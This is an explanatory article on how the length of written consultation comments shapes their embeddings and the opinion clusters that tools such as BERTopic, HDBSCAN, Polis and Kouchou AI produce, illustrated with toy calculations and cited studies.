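# How comment length shapes the clusters found in participants' written opinions

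## How does a written comment end up in an opinion cluster?

An opinion cluster is a group of written comments that software has put together because their texts are similar by some numerical measure. Public bodies and survey researchers use these clusters when an open question draws more answers than their staff can read. According to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million online submissions, and a tool named Arlequin AI clustered contributions to it. The city of Cambridge used a similar tool for a 2024 planning consultation, and its consultation team estimated that this halved the time it needed to analyse the written answers.

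The comments that go into these tools vary widely in length. Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, analysed 14,238 answers in which American childcare and early-education providers described their biggest current challenges. The answers averaged 15.6 words, and the longest had 299. About one in fourteen was a single word, and more than a third had five words or fewer. A cluster map shows each answer as one dot, whatever its length, and readers tend to assume that people whose dots are close together think alike. Whether that assumption is right depends on how the tool turns each answer into a position on the map.

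### From words to a vector

Suppose a council proposes to ban cars from Station Street, and a resident answers, "Cars should stay." Software first cuts the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This comment has three tokens, if we ignore the full stop and the marker or two that real systems add. An encoder, a neural network trained on a lot of text, then turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. A token's vector depends on the words around it, so "stay" gets a different vector here than in "a short stay in hospital".

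That leaves one vector per token, but the later steps need one per comment. The most common solution is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors. Some encoders use the vector of a single marker token instead. The result is the comment's embedding, a list of numbers that usually have no identifiable meaning individually. The default encoder in BERTopic, a widely used open-source package for clustering texts, produces 384 numbers per text, and an OpenAI encoder that Jiang and colleagues also tried produces 1,536.

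Suppose each word has a made-up vector of just two numbers, with (4, 0) for "cars", (2, 2) for "should" and (0, 4) for "stay". The comment's embedding is their average, (2, 2). Another resident writes "Cars should go", and "go" has the vector (6, −2). The embedding of that comment is the average of its three vectors, (4, 0).

Cosine similarity measures how closely two such vectors point the same way. Multiply them number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

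cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

For the two residents this gives 8 / (2.83 × 4), or about 0.71. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. The formula doesn't measure agreement, so two people who contradict each other in nearly the same words can score high.

Truncation can also happen at this stage. Every encoder has a maximum number of tokens, set by its design or its settings, and the software drops any text past that limit. With a limit of two tokens, both residents' comments would become "Cars should", losing the word that carried the view. Both embeddings would be (3, 1), and their cosine similarity would be exactly 1. Real limits run to hundreds of tokens, so a three-word comment is never truncated, but a long comment that reaches its point in the last paragraph can lose that point.

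Many pipelines also scale each vector to unit length by dividing it by its magnitude, which keeps only its direction. The resident's (2, 2) becomes (0.71, 0.71). "Length" here means the vector's magnitude, not the comment's word count. Word count can still affect an embedding's direction, for example through averaging over more or fewer tokens, and scaling doesn't remove that effect. For unit vectors, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(a, b), so a clustering method that uses distances is in effect using cosine similarity. After scaling, the vectors for the two residents whose comments weren't truncated are about 0.77 apart.

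### From vectors to groups

Each embedding contains hundreds of numbers, and distances in that many dimensions tend to even out, so a comment's nearest neighbour is not much nearer than any other comment. Most pipelines therefore reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions before clustering, usually with UMAP. It links each comment to its nearest neighbours, then moves the points around in a smaller space until linked comments are close together and unlinked ones are apart. The practitioner nishio, who writes about Japanese opinion maps, compares this to pressing a rubber membrane onto an object to catch its shape. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older alternative, is more like turning the object to find its widest side. UMAP is good at keeping neighbours together but preserves the distances between far-apart groups less reliably. It also links neighbouring comments regardless of why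 their embeddings were close.

The software then groups the comments. In the simplest method, k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The software places k centres among the points, assigns each comment to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the comments assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every comment ends up in a group, even one that resembles nothing else in the collection.

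HDBSCAN groups comments that lie close together in dense areas. For each comment, it measures the distance to, say, the fifth-nearest neighbour, and a small distance means the area is dense. It links the comments into one network, counting a link as long if either end lies in a sparse area, then removes links from the longest down, which breaks the network into pieces. Pieces below a minimum size don't count as clusters. Those that hold together over a wide range of cut-off lengths become the final clusters, and comments that broke off earlier are labelled outliers and belong to no cluster.

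In return, the analyst gives up some control over the number of clusters. In nishio's working notes, *pTTTC2024-11-12* (2024), the aim was to get 30 to 100 clusters from 7,574 texts in a Japanese election project. HDBSCAN has no setting for that, so the analyst can only lower the minimum cluster size and see whether more clusters appear. Participants can also be left out of a report if their comments fall into the outlier bin. Jiang and colleagues found that switching to the encoder that outputs 1,536 numbers did not by itself make the topics more coherent, and that the switch was accompanied by a greater loss of data.

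Some researchers assign the outliers to clusters afterwards. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, illustrates the whole sequence. The researchers first deleted frequent words such as "AI", so that shared phrasing would not drive the clusters. They embedded each metaphor as 768 numbers, reduced these to 20 with UMAP, scaled the result to unit length and ran HDBSCAN. Finally, they averaged the embeddings in each cluster and used the averages to assign the outliers, so the finished clusters include some metaphors that did not help define them.

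Labelling is the last step, so it doesn't affect which comments are grouped together. BERTopic treats all the comments in a cluster as one long document and picks out words that are frequent there and rare in the other clusters. Other tools use a large language model to generate a title from a sample of the comments. A readable label is weak evidence that the comments in a cluster share a view, because a language model can produce one for nearly any set of comments.

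### What the consultation tools do

Deliberation tools vary this recipe, and the variations matter for length. Descriptions of one such tool, Talk to the City from the AI Objectives Institute, disagree. The page *Talk to the City* by nishio describes clustering with BERTopic, UMAP and HDBSCAN. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) instead lists prompts for a language model, GPT-4 by default, to extract claims from the responses, cluster them on two levels, merge them and summarise them. The two accounts probably refer to different versions. If the card is right about the later one, that version has no averaged embedding for length to affect, though the language model could still treat long and short answers differently.

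Kouchou AI, a Japanese adaptation of Talk to the City released in 2025, still uses embeddings. Hiroshima Prefecture tested it on 2,953 answers about the region's digital future, which ranged from short phrases to texts of 3,000 characters. A language model first extracted 3,179 separate opinions from the answers and rewrote each so that it made sense alone. The tool then embedded the opinions, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and merged similar opinions step by step into a two-level hierarchy of clusters. A language model wrote the cluster labels.

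The rewriting step changes the text that gets clustered. It shortened a long answer about disability services to a sentence or two. One resident wrote only the equivalent of "applying for bulky waste collection". Using a prompt written by prefecture staff, the step turned this into a wish to digitise the application and make the procedure easy. That guess is plausible, but the resident had not said it, and the prefecture's report gives the example as a warning. The report also notes that the clustering put regional safety and tourism into one group, whose meaning was not obvious at a glance. The language model had fluently titled the group as a fusion of the two.

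On BCause, a discussion platform from the Open University, participants or an argument-detection model first sort contributions into issues, positions and arguments. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes how the platform then groups similar arguments with fuzzy c-means, a relative of k-means that gives each item a degree of membership in every cluster. A language model titles the clusters. Users can choose from two to eight clusters, so the way a debate divides into camps depends partly on that setting. BCause also makes a separate map of themes by applying UMAP to the arguments' sentence embeddings.

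### Clustering votes instead of words

Polis, perhaps the best-known tool in this area, instead forms its opinion groups from participants' responses to short statements. Participants write the statements, each at most 140 characters long (Gelauff, *It Takes Three to Converse*, 2026), and other participants respond with agree, disagree or pass. The responses fill a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Many cells stay empty because few people see every statement. Polis reduces the table with PCA and groups the rows with k-means. It chooses the number of groups using the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close participants are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group.

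The *Algorithms* page of the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, states that the software doesn't use natural language processing. Polis represents each participant as a row of votes, whether they wrote five statements or none, and places two participants close together when they voted alike. The length of a statement therefore can't enter the calculation directly, though it could have an indirect effect because a wordier statement may draw more passes. Text clustering, by contrast, groups people by the words they chose rather than the positions they took in a vote.

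Vote clusters have defects too. They can only reflect positions on statements that somebody has submitted. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges on its *Opinion Groups* page that k-means is very limited in the patterns it can find. Gelauff, who examined 119 Polis conversations, points out that the software can report only two to five groups, and that nobody can reproduce the exported groups from the votes alone, because each round of calculation starts from the previous one. Text is also used in the wider Polis family, where a community notebook, patcon's *Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, maps and groups statements by their content, but these groups don't affect a participant's place among the voters.

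### Three comments on Station Street

Most consultations have no votes to work with, only text. So put two more comments next to "Cars should stay."

A shopkeeper writes 200 words about deliveries, elderly customers who arrive by car, the bus that comes twice an hour and last year's roadworks, and concludes that the council should drop the ban. A parent's comment is the same length and also covers deliveries, elderly neighbours, the bus and the roadworks, but the parent concludes that the ban should start tomorrow.

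No step from tokenising to clustering takes a participant's view as an input, so the three-word objection may not be grouped with the shopkeeper's, even though both oppose the ban. The steps use directions and distances between embeddings, and by those measures the shopkeeper's comment is close to the parent's. The two comments mention the same things and are also the same length, and any part of their closeness that comes from the shared length is a length effect. The short objection, meanwhile, may be placed near "Cars should go" or treated as an outlier. A council that then counted the participants in each cluster would find one large cluster about traffic and access that included both a supporter and an opponent of the ban, and it would miss an objector whose answer was clear.

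## Why does the length of a comment show in its embedding?

An embedding has the same number of entries however long the comment is, and no entry stands for the word count. Length affects the embedding indirectly, most simply through the averaging of token vectors. As more vectors are averaged, the result depends less on the particular words the writer chose and lies closer to what all the comments have in common. Long comments should therefore have similar embeddings, even when their authors want different things.

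Averaging is probably only part of the reason that length shows in an embedding. Researchers have also pointed to how encoders process long inputs, the extra content in longer texts, and the encoders' training data. These explanations lead to different predictions for the short answers that make up the bulk of most consultations.

### A toy model of averaging

The toy model below uses a few lines of algebra and invented numbers to show how a comment's length can outweigh the view it expresses. It does not measure any real encoder.

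Suppose that every token vector is the sum of three parts:

token vector = m + v + noise

The part m is the same for every token in the consultation. It stands for the shared topic, ordinary grammar and anything the encoder adds to all texts. The part v stands for the writer's view and is the same for all of that writer's tokens. The noise is whatever is specific to one word and unrelated to the view, as with "roadworks" or "Tuesday". Its mean is zero, and its squared magnitude averages s².

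Averaging the n tokens of a comment leaves m and v unchanged, because every token contains both. The noise vectors point in different directions and partly cancel. The sum of n independent noise vectors has a squared magnitude of about ns², because the dot products between different noise vectors average zero. Dividing the sum by n divides its squared magnitude by n², which leaves about s²/n. The squared magnitude of the noise is therefore about a quarter of a single token's in a comment of 4 tokens, and about a hundredth in a comment of 100.

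For two comments a and b, with nₐ and n_b tokens, the cosine similarity is then roughly

cos(a, b) ≈ (|m|² + vₐ·v_b) / √[(|m|² + |vₐ|² + s²/nₐ)(|m|² + |v_b|² + s²/n_b)]

The product vₐ·v_b equals |v|² if the two writers share a view, 0 if their views are unrelated and −|v|² if they are opposed. Comment length affects only the denominator of the similarity. A short comment has more leftover noise, which makes its vector larger without turning it towards any other comment, so its similarity to other comments shrinks towards 0.

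Set |m|² = 1, |v|² = 0.25 and s² = 10. A 4-token comment then has a squared magnitude of 1 + 0.25 + 2.5 = 3.75, and a 100-token comment has 1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.35. Two long comments with unrelated views score 1/1.35, or 0.74. A long and a short comment with the same view score 1.25/√(3.75 × 1.35), or 0.56. Two short comments with the same view score only 1.25/3.75, or 0.33. The full set looks like this:

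| Lengths of the two comments | Same view | Unrelated views | Opposite views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 tokens | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 4 and 100 tokens | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 4 and 4 tokens | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Within each row, comments that share a view score highest, so an analyst who compared only comments of equal length would get the order right. But the order can be wrong when a collection mixes lengths. Two long comments with unrelated views are closer than any pair that includes a short comment. Two long comments with opposing views score 0.56, the same as a long and a short comment that share a view. On Station Street, the shopkeeper is therefore at least as close to the parent who wants the ban as to the resident who wrote "Cars should stay."

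The model assumes that m, v and the noise are at right angles to each other. It also assumes that the noise in different tokens is independent, but real words come in related groups, whose noise cancels more slowly. Finally, it assumes that every token carries the view equally, whereas the shopkeeper states a view in only one sentence out of many. This last assumption overstates how strongly a long comment's embedding reflects the view, since averaging would dilute a view that only a few tokens carry.

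The result also depends on the values of s² and |v|². The score of 0.74 is higher than 0.56 because s² is large. With everything else fixed, the two scores would be equal at s² = 3, and below that the shared view would score higher. If the view is weaker, length scores higher at a smaller s². With |v|² = 0.1, this happens once s² exceeds about 1.

### The common direction

Long comments with unrelated views look similar mostly because of the shared part m. If m were zero, their similarity would be zero, however many tokens went into each average. Real encoders have something like m, called the common direction, which nearly all the embeddings in a collection share, so even unrelated texts look somewhat alike.

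The average similarity between two texts' embeddings depends mostly on the encoder. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared five encoders on the same sentences from scientific abstracts. The average similarity between two sentences was about 0.14 under all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.77 under e5-large-v2. Switching from abstracts to novels or encyclopedia articles shifted the e5 figure by only about 0.06 at most. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) found a similar spread with Reddit comments. Random pairs averaged 0.11 under all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.52 under BGE, a widely used open encoder, and 0.92 under DeBERTa, a language model not tuned for comparing sentences.

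Part of the common direction may come from ordinary words. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) reports that mean pooling produced embeddings with very little variance, and attributes this to the many tokens that recur in every text. This explanation fits the toy model, but it is the researchers' interpretation and they did not test it separately.

In the toy model, the cosine similarity between a comment and m is 0.52 for 4 tokens and 0.86 for 100, so long comments should be closer to the common direction. Liu and Shu checked this by comparing each Reddit comment with the average of the collection. Closeness to the average correlated with the logarithm of the comment's length, at 0.52 under DeBERTa and 0.60 under BGE. The toy model fits all-mpnet-base-v2 less well, because that encoder's similarities hardly changed when Liu and Shu cut the same comments to different lengths.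 Averaging alone would make similarity rise steeply with length there too, so something in the encoder's training has probably counteracted it.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) seems to contradict all this. Over 4,410 examples, the researchers correlated each of 368 embedding entries with the length of a text relative to its original. The correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the researchers concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift cosine similarity much.

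The spread of 0.2 in the correlations with length suggests that many entries carry a little information about length, since chance alone would produce a spread of only about 0.015 with 4,410 independent examples. Cosine similarity adds up the contributions of all the entries, so many small effects can add up to a large one. The search does suggest that no single entry works as a word counter.

### How noisy are real tokens?

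The toy model holds only if the token vectors within a comment differ a lot. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Mean pooling keeps the average of the token vectors and discards how they spread around it, so two texts with very different tokens could end up with nearly the same embedding. Hara and colleagues scored how badly this happens, from 0 to 1, over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. The language model BERT scored 0.396, while GTE, an encoder built by tuning BERT on pairs of related texts, scored 0.018. The researchers attribute the difference to the token vectors within a text, which lie closer together in tuned encoders.

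In the toy model's terms, tuning shrinks s². Hara and colleagues designed their score on the assumption that the spread of a text's tokens is at most twice the squared magnitude of their average. In the toy model's 100-token comment, the spread is more than seven times the squared magnitude, so s² = 10 is probably too high for a well-tuned encoder. At the limit of two, s² would be about 2.6, just below the 3 needed for length to outweigh a shared view of the toy model's strength. Length would still outweigh a weaker view, and the part of the embedding that depends on the writer's position may well be weak in consultation comments, which mostly discuss the same topic in the same vocabulary.

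Tuning doesn't always help either. On the same test, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, worse than the 0.242 of the model it was tuned from. The tuned encoder belongs to the same family as BERTopic's default encoder.

### Repeating a comment

Averaging can't fully explain how length affects an embedding. If "Cars should stay" is repeated a hundred times, each word still makes up a third of the text. An encoder that only averaged fixed word vectors would therefore give the repeated text the same embedding as the original, as would older methods based on word frequencies.

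Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, tested this by repeating questions 100 times, which lengthened them without changing their meaning. They used MiniLM, a small language model that they had tuned on pairs of questions from the website Quora. The similarity between "what is NLP?" (natural language processing) and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42. For two questions that mean nearly the same thing, about natural language processing and computational linguistics, it rose from 0.50 to 0.63. The gap between the related and the unrelated pair therefore shrank by about half. Similarities also rose across a standard collection of sentence pairs.

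Xiao and colleagues explain this through attention, which an encoder uses to mix information between words. In each layer, attention updates a token's vector using a weighted average over all the tokens in the text, with weights that add up to 1. Repeating the text copies the words but not the marker token at the start, so the marker's share of the attention falls. The freed share goes to the words in proportion to what they already had, so the dominant words, usually the topical ones, gain most. All the token vectors then move closer to those of the dominant words, and this effect builds up from layer to layer.

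The derivation ignores word order, but Xiao and colleagues found that this is tolerable for tuned encoders. They shuffled the words of one sentence in each pair and measured how much the distribution of similarities changed. On a scale where 0 means no change, the result was 0.766 for untuned MiniLM and 0.258 for a tuned version.

The untuned MiniLM showed the opposite pattern, with similarities falling after repetition. The tuned version was trained on questions that averaged 13.9 tokens, and almost none had more than 30. Its embeddings were spread evenly in different directions for texts of that length, but crowded together for longer ones. This suggests that the length effect depends partly on the lengths of the texts used to train an encoder, not only on its architecture.

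### Attention as a filter

*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader theory, in which attention itself smooths longer texts more strongly. The weights in attention are positive and add up to 1, so each round of it pulls a text's token vectors towards each other. Engineers call this kind of operation a low-pass filter. It keeps the constant part of a signal (here, what all the tokens share) and weakens the rapid changes (here, the differences from one token to the next).

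How much of those differences can survive one layer depends on a number the researchers call σₐ, multiplied by a factor that comes from the layer's learned weights. A smaller σₐ means stronger smoothing. Assuming that the quantities behind the attention scores follow bell curves, and writing σₛ² for the variance of the scores, Zhou and colleagues derive a ceiling for a text of n tokens:

σₐ ≤ √[ n / (2 × √(1 + e^(−2σₛ²)) × (n − 1)^(3/2) + 1) ]

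For σₛ = 1, the ceiling is 0.53 at 5 tokens, 0.22 at 100 and 0.17 at 300. For long texts, it falls roughly as the inverse fourth root of the length, so a text must be about sixteen times longer to halve it. The decline is slow, but encoders apply attention repeatedly (BGE's base version has twelve layers), and a modest difference per layer can grow.

Zhou and colleagues measured σₐ directly, because its upper bound can fall with length even if σₐ itself doesn't. They used the last layer of five encoders and texts of up to 500 tokens from a medical collection. σₐ fell with length in four of the encoders but rose in the fifth, E5. They tentatively attribute the rise to unusual attention patterns in E5's deeper layers.

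Attention smooths a text by making its tokens more alike, but a cluster map depends on whether different texts become more alike. Mean pooling removes the differences between tokens anyway, so for two long texts to converge, their averages must also be close. Zhou and colleagues assume that long texts in natural language generally have close averages. In support, they averaged BGE's raw word vectors, taken from before any attention, and found that longer texts came out more similar. This is good evidence for both the assumption and the toy model, since the effect appeared without attention. Zhou and colleagues still regard attention's filtering as the main cause.

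They ran several tests that try to separate length from content:

- **Two repeated words.** They compared a text that repeats "dog" with one that repeats "cat". The embeddings became more similar as the texts got longer, although the two never shared a word. This is the cleanest of the tests, because the content stays fixed, but nobody writes to a council like that.
- **Summaries.** They had a language model shorten the medical texts to a few sentences, and again to a single sentence of at most ten tokens. The embeddings of the longer versions crowded together more. Summaries keep the gist but drop details, so this test changes the amount of content along with the length.
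- **Sharper attention.** They adjusted the encoders so that each token attends more selectively, which weakens the smoothing. The similarity between long texts fell, as the theory predicts.

Zhou and colleagues tested embeddings on a task close to finding out people's views, classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. With BGE, accuracy was 75.6% for reviews of under 100 tokens and 59.0% for reviews of 400 to 500 tokens. Half of the reviews in this dataset are positive, so guessing would score about 50%. Truncation probably doesn't explain the drop, because encoders of this type usually accept around 512 tokens. But long reviews may themselves be harder to classify, since a reviewer with more space may retell the plot and praise the acting before panning the film. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the drop was due to smoothing.

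The same trend appears in newer encoders built from large language models. Zhou and colleagues tested three of them on much longer texts. On one collection, the average similarity under NV-Embed-v2 rose from 0.32 in the shortest length band (up to 1,000) to 0.59 in the band from 2,000 to 3,000. Under e5-mistral-7b-instruct, it rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. Few consultation comments reach even the second band.

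### Is it length, or how much people say?

Gao and colleagues argue that embeddings crowd together because pooling blends different meanings into one vector, and that length matters mainly because longer texts tend to change more in meaning as they go on. They think most of this work is wrong about the cause. They call the change in meaning semantic shift, and calculate it by adding up the distances between consecutive sentences and multiplying the total by the average distance between all pairs of sentences in the text.

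Their mathematical case rests on two theorems. The first concerns how far a text's embedding moves from those of its own sentences, which matters for comments that make several points. The second concerns the whole collection. Take n vectors of unit length with an average similarity of S, so that their average distance, counted as one minus similarity, is 1 − S. Replace each vector with the average of itself and k others drawn at random. Theorem 2 states that the average distance must fall, and that it falls further as k grows. The proof gives the expected loss exactly:

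loss = (1 − α²)(1 − S)/n, where α = (n − 1 − k) / ((k + 1)(n − 1))

Gao and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, and it is, but it is too small to affect the results of any clustering method. Since α lies between 0 and 1, the loss is always smaller than (1 − S)/n, which is 1/n of the original distance. That is less than 0.1% in a consultation with 1,000 comments, and it would be less than 0.01% in the survey of 14,238 childcare providers.

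The effect that matters comes from a step the theorem leaves out. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and the loss formula applies before anyone scales the results back to unit length. Gao and colleagues add a remark that cosine distance falls further because of this shrinking, but they don't calculate by how much. A rough calculation is easy, however. If each new vector is the average of j old ones and the collection is large, the average cosine similarity becomes about

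jS / (1 + (j − 1)S)

With S = 0.4, averaging two vectors raises the similarity to 0.57, and averaging ten raises it to 0.87. Averaging ten cuts the average distance by more than three quarters, from 0.6 to 0.13. So the argument's practical importance depends on rescaling, which cosine similarity does automatically.

This is the toy model with sentences in place of tokens. S corresponds to the common direction and 1 − S to the noise. If S is zero, the formula gives zero for any j, so pooling can't make unrelated texts more similar unless they already had something in common.

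Measurements by Jina AI, a company that makes encoders, give a rough check on the formula. With the company's own encoder, 1,460 document texts averaging 119 words had a mean similarity of 0.343. After the company joined the texts in groups of ten, the mean similarity rose to 0.658. The formula correctly predicts a rise, but its figure of 0.84 is much too high. One might expect this, because the encoder processes the joined text as a whole and does more than average ten finished embeddings.

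Gao and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than their theorem. They split texts into sentences and lengthened each one to as many as ten sentences by repeating it, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the collection. With abstracts and the large version of BGE, repetition reduced the average distance a little. Adding random sentences reduced it about three times as much, and the reduction from adding the following sentences was in between. The order was the same for the three encoders and two collections whose results they report in detail.

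Gao and colleagues also checked whether texts kept their nearest neighbours, which matters more for clustering than average distance does, because clusters would hardly change if every similarity rose by the same amount. They looked up the nearest neighbours of 1,000 original sentences, then searched again among the lengthened versions. After repetition, the top match was the same at least 98% of the time. For abstracts embedded with BGE, adding the sentences that followed lowered this to about 72% for two-sentence texts and 42% for ten-sentence texts. Random additions lowered it to about 57% for ten-sentence texts.

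The 42% figure probably overstates the harm. When each text consists of a sentence and the nine after it, neighbouring texts share nine sentences, so a search for one sentence can easily return a text that contains it but starts elsewhere. This overlap may also be why adding random sentences damaged the top match less than adding the following sentences did, although Gao and colleagues describe random mixing as the most harmful of the three. Still, the large contrast with repetition supports their main claim that adding new content does more harm than just adding words.

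Repeating text still reduced distances somewhat in these experiments, as it did for Xiao and colleagues, so extra words seem to have some effect even without new content. Jina AI also attributes the bias to content and claims that documents lengthened by copying would show none, but it reports no test of this, and both sets of repetition experiments suggest otherwise.

Length and content are hard to separate in consultation comments, because people write more when they have more to say. Gao and colleagues' measure also mixes the two, since it adds up the distances between consecutive sentences and so tends to grow with every sentence. If two long comments are close together because each covers five issues, an analyst may call that a content effect, but a comment that makes one of those points in a single sentence will still be far from both.

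### Learning that length matters

An encoder can also learn to use length as a clue during training. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, examined four datasets used to train models to judge whether two texts match. In all four, matching pairs tended to be similar in length, so a model can predict matches partly from the texts' lengths, without using their meaning. Among the question pairs in the Quora test data, 41% of those in the band with the most similar lengths were true matches, compared with 24% in the band with the least similar lengths.

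The models evidently used length as a clue. When the researchers rebalanced the test data so that length no longer helped, performance fell in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which of six length bands a text came from, using only a model's internal representation of it. For a model called ESIM, the classifier was right 58% of the time before ESIM was trained on Quora pairs and 66% afterwards. For BERT, it was right 73% of the time before this training and 71% afterwards, so BERT's representations already contained plenty of information about length.

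These models classify pairs of texts rather than producing embeddings for clustering. But encoders often learn from the same kind of pairs, and Xiao and colleagues tuned theirs on Quora questions. If the same tendency carries over, embeddings would be closer when two texts have similar lengths, even if both are short, which none of the other explanations predicts.

### From 5 words to 300

Most comments in consultations and surveys are between 5 and 300 words long, and the explanations differ on where in that range length should affect the embedding.

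If averaging is the main cause, added length matters most when comments are short. With one token per word, the toy model gives two comments with unrelated views a similarity of 0.31 at 5 words, 0.52 at 15, 0.69 at 50 and 0.78 at 300. About four fifths of that rise happens before the fiftieth word. Most answers in the childcare survey are short enough that similarity still rises steeply with length, whereas going from 100 to 300 words would hardly change it.

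The filter theory also predicts that similarity rises with length, but more and more slowly. The evidence for it is of little use for typical comments, because Zhou and colleagues grouped natural texts into bands 50 or 100 tokens wide, and nearly all of the childcare answers would fall into the first band or two. Their results apply much more to comments of several hundred words than to the difference between a five-word answer and a thirty-word one.

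If Gao and colleagues are right, the number of distinct points in a comment should affect its embedding more than the number of words. A 300-word comment that repeats over and over that cars should stay would remain fairly close to one that says it once. The shopkeeper's and the parent's comments would both move towards the centre of the collection, because each raises several issues.

Xiao and colleagues' results point to the encoder's training data as a possible cause. An encoder tuned on short questions may handle comments of up to about 30 words well but place longer ones too close together, while one trained on a wider range of lengths may show a weaker effect. This would fit the large differences between encoders, which neither averaging nor attention explains by itself.

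The explanations differ most in what they predict for two five-word comments about different things. Averaging leaves so much noise in both embeddings that they should land far from each other and from all other comments, whereas a learned preference for equal lengths should pull them together.

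## Do very short comments collapse together or scatter?

Under averaging, very short comments should scatter rather than collapse together, even though they contain little to tell them apart. In the toy model, the similarity between two comments with unrelated views is only 0.31 at five words and falls to 0.09 at one word.

Short Reddit comments scatter more than long ones under DeBERTa. Liu and Shu compared random pairs of comments and found an average similarity of 0.879 when both had fewer than 15 words, against 0.970 when both had more than 120. Both figures are high because DeBERTa's embeddings share a strong common direction. As distances (one minus the similarity), they are 0.121 and 0.030, so the short comments were about four times as far apart.

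The pattern depends on the encoder, though. Liu and Shu also cut long answers to various lengths, using text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. DeBERTa again placed the shortest versions furthest apart, while under BGE length made almost no difference. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity fell as the texts grew to about 40 words, so the shortest versions were more alike than the medium-length ones. An, Kalinowski and Greenberg (2021), in *Clustering and Network Analysis for the Embedding Spaces of Sentences and Sub-Sentences*, found that sentence fragments generally clustered better than full sentences, which we wouldn't expect if short texts simply scattered. A fragment may lose a distracting clause along with some length, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of length.

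### Answers that many people give

The toy model gives every word its own random noise, but an encoder gives identical texts identical vectors. If fifty people write "more money", their comments all sit on a single point with a similarity of 1, however noisy an average of two words is. Identical texts are common among very short answers but very rare among 200-word ones, unless people are copying a campaign letter.

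Short answers are also normal in many surveys. During the pandemic, a US government survey asked people when COVID-19 had first affected their daily lives, then asked, "Why do you say that?" The median reply to this follow-up was 8 words, and the median across all such follow-ups was 5, according to slides published by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM). Of the 14,238 answers about childcare that Jiang and colleagues analysed, about 1,050 (7.4%) were a single word and about 4,900 (34.6%) had one to five words. All of them answered the same question, so many are bound to repeat each other.

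Identical short answers can form a real cluster. If fifty people name money as their biggest worry, an analyst would want to see that. Stock replies such as "none" are harder to interpret. For a question about what respondents like to do in a new city, Pew Research Center (2020) had its coders count "Nothing" and "None" as answers, but "Don't know", "Not sure" and "No comment" as refusals. An encoder has no such rule, so it could well place "None" near "No comment" and mix people who had answered with people who had declined to.

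Shared words matter even when comments aren't identical. In the toy model, sharing two words raises the similarity of two five-word comments with unrelated views from 0.31 to 0.55. That is higher than the 0.38 for two five-word comments that share a view but no words. Between 100-word comments, two shared words change the similarity by about 0.001.

A shared greeting could be enough to draw short comments together, because it makes up a large share of their words. "Hi all, cars should stay" has five words, and two of them are the greeting. The best evidence comes from a system that picks out the relevant sentences in a document. *ScopeIt* (2020) reports that salutations and signatures clustered together in the system's embedding space. Those sentences contained only a greeting or a signature, however, and nobody seems to have measured how far a greeting moves a short comment that also contains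 a view. Opening with an @mention of the same account could have a similar effect on short comments, but that also lacks a direct test.

### When the subject is only in the question

People who answer a question often leave out its subject. "Too expensive" could refer to rent, childcare or a council's parking permits, and a reader has to see the question to know which. *Clustering students' open-ended questionnaire answers* (2018) notes that short texts can share words but be about different things, though the question can give even a one-word answer a very specific context.

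An encoder has this context only if someone includes it in the input. Suppose the council asks "Do you support the ban?" and then "Do you have any other comments?" A "No" to the first question opposes the ban, while a "No" to the second means the person has nothing to add. If the council embeds only the answers, without the questions, both get the same embedding.

Within a single question, the missing subject matters less because it is the same for everybody. Bare phrases such as "not enough" or "too much" might collapse together because they sound alike, or scatter because each consists of two rather noisy words. Jiang and colleagues obtained more coherent topics after adding the question to each answer, turning "Income." into a full exchange, which suggests that the missing context still matters. They measured coherence by whether a topic's top words tend to occur in the same answers, which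 doesn't show whether the bare phrases had previously been clustered together or scattered.

### Start and end markers

Many encoders add a marker token at the start of each text and another at the end. These markers are 2 of the 102 tokens in a 100-word comment, but 2 of the 3 in the answer "income". If the software includes them when it averages the token vectors, most of a one-word answer's embedding comes from tokens that every comment has.

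The toy model can show how much this might matter. Suppose that each marker has the same vector in every comment, that this vector is as large as an ordinary token's, and that it points in a direction of its own. Two comments with unrelated views then have these similarities:

| Words in each comment | Average of the words only | Average including two markers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
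| 10 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When the average includes the markers, one-word comments are nearly as close together as 100-word comments, and comments of around five words scatter most. So whether one-word answers collapse could depend on whether the code includes the markers. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) reports that researchers generally leave out these special tokens and use a simple average. But code that averages everything the encoder outputs will include them.

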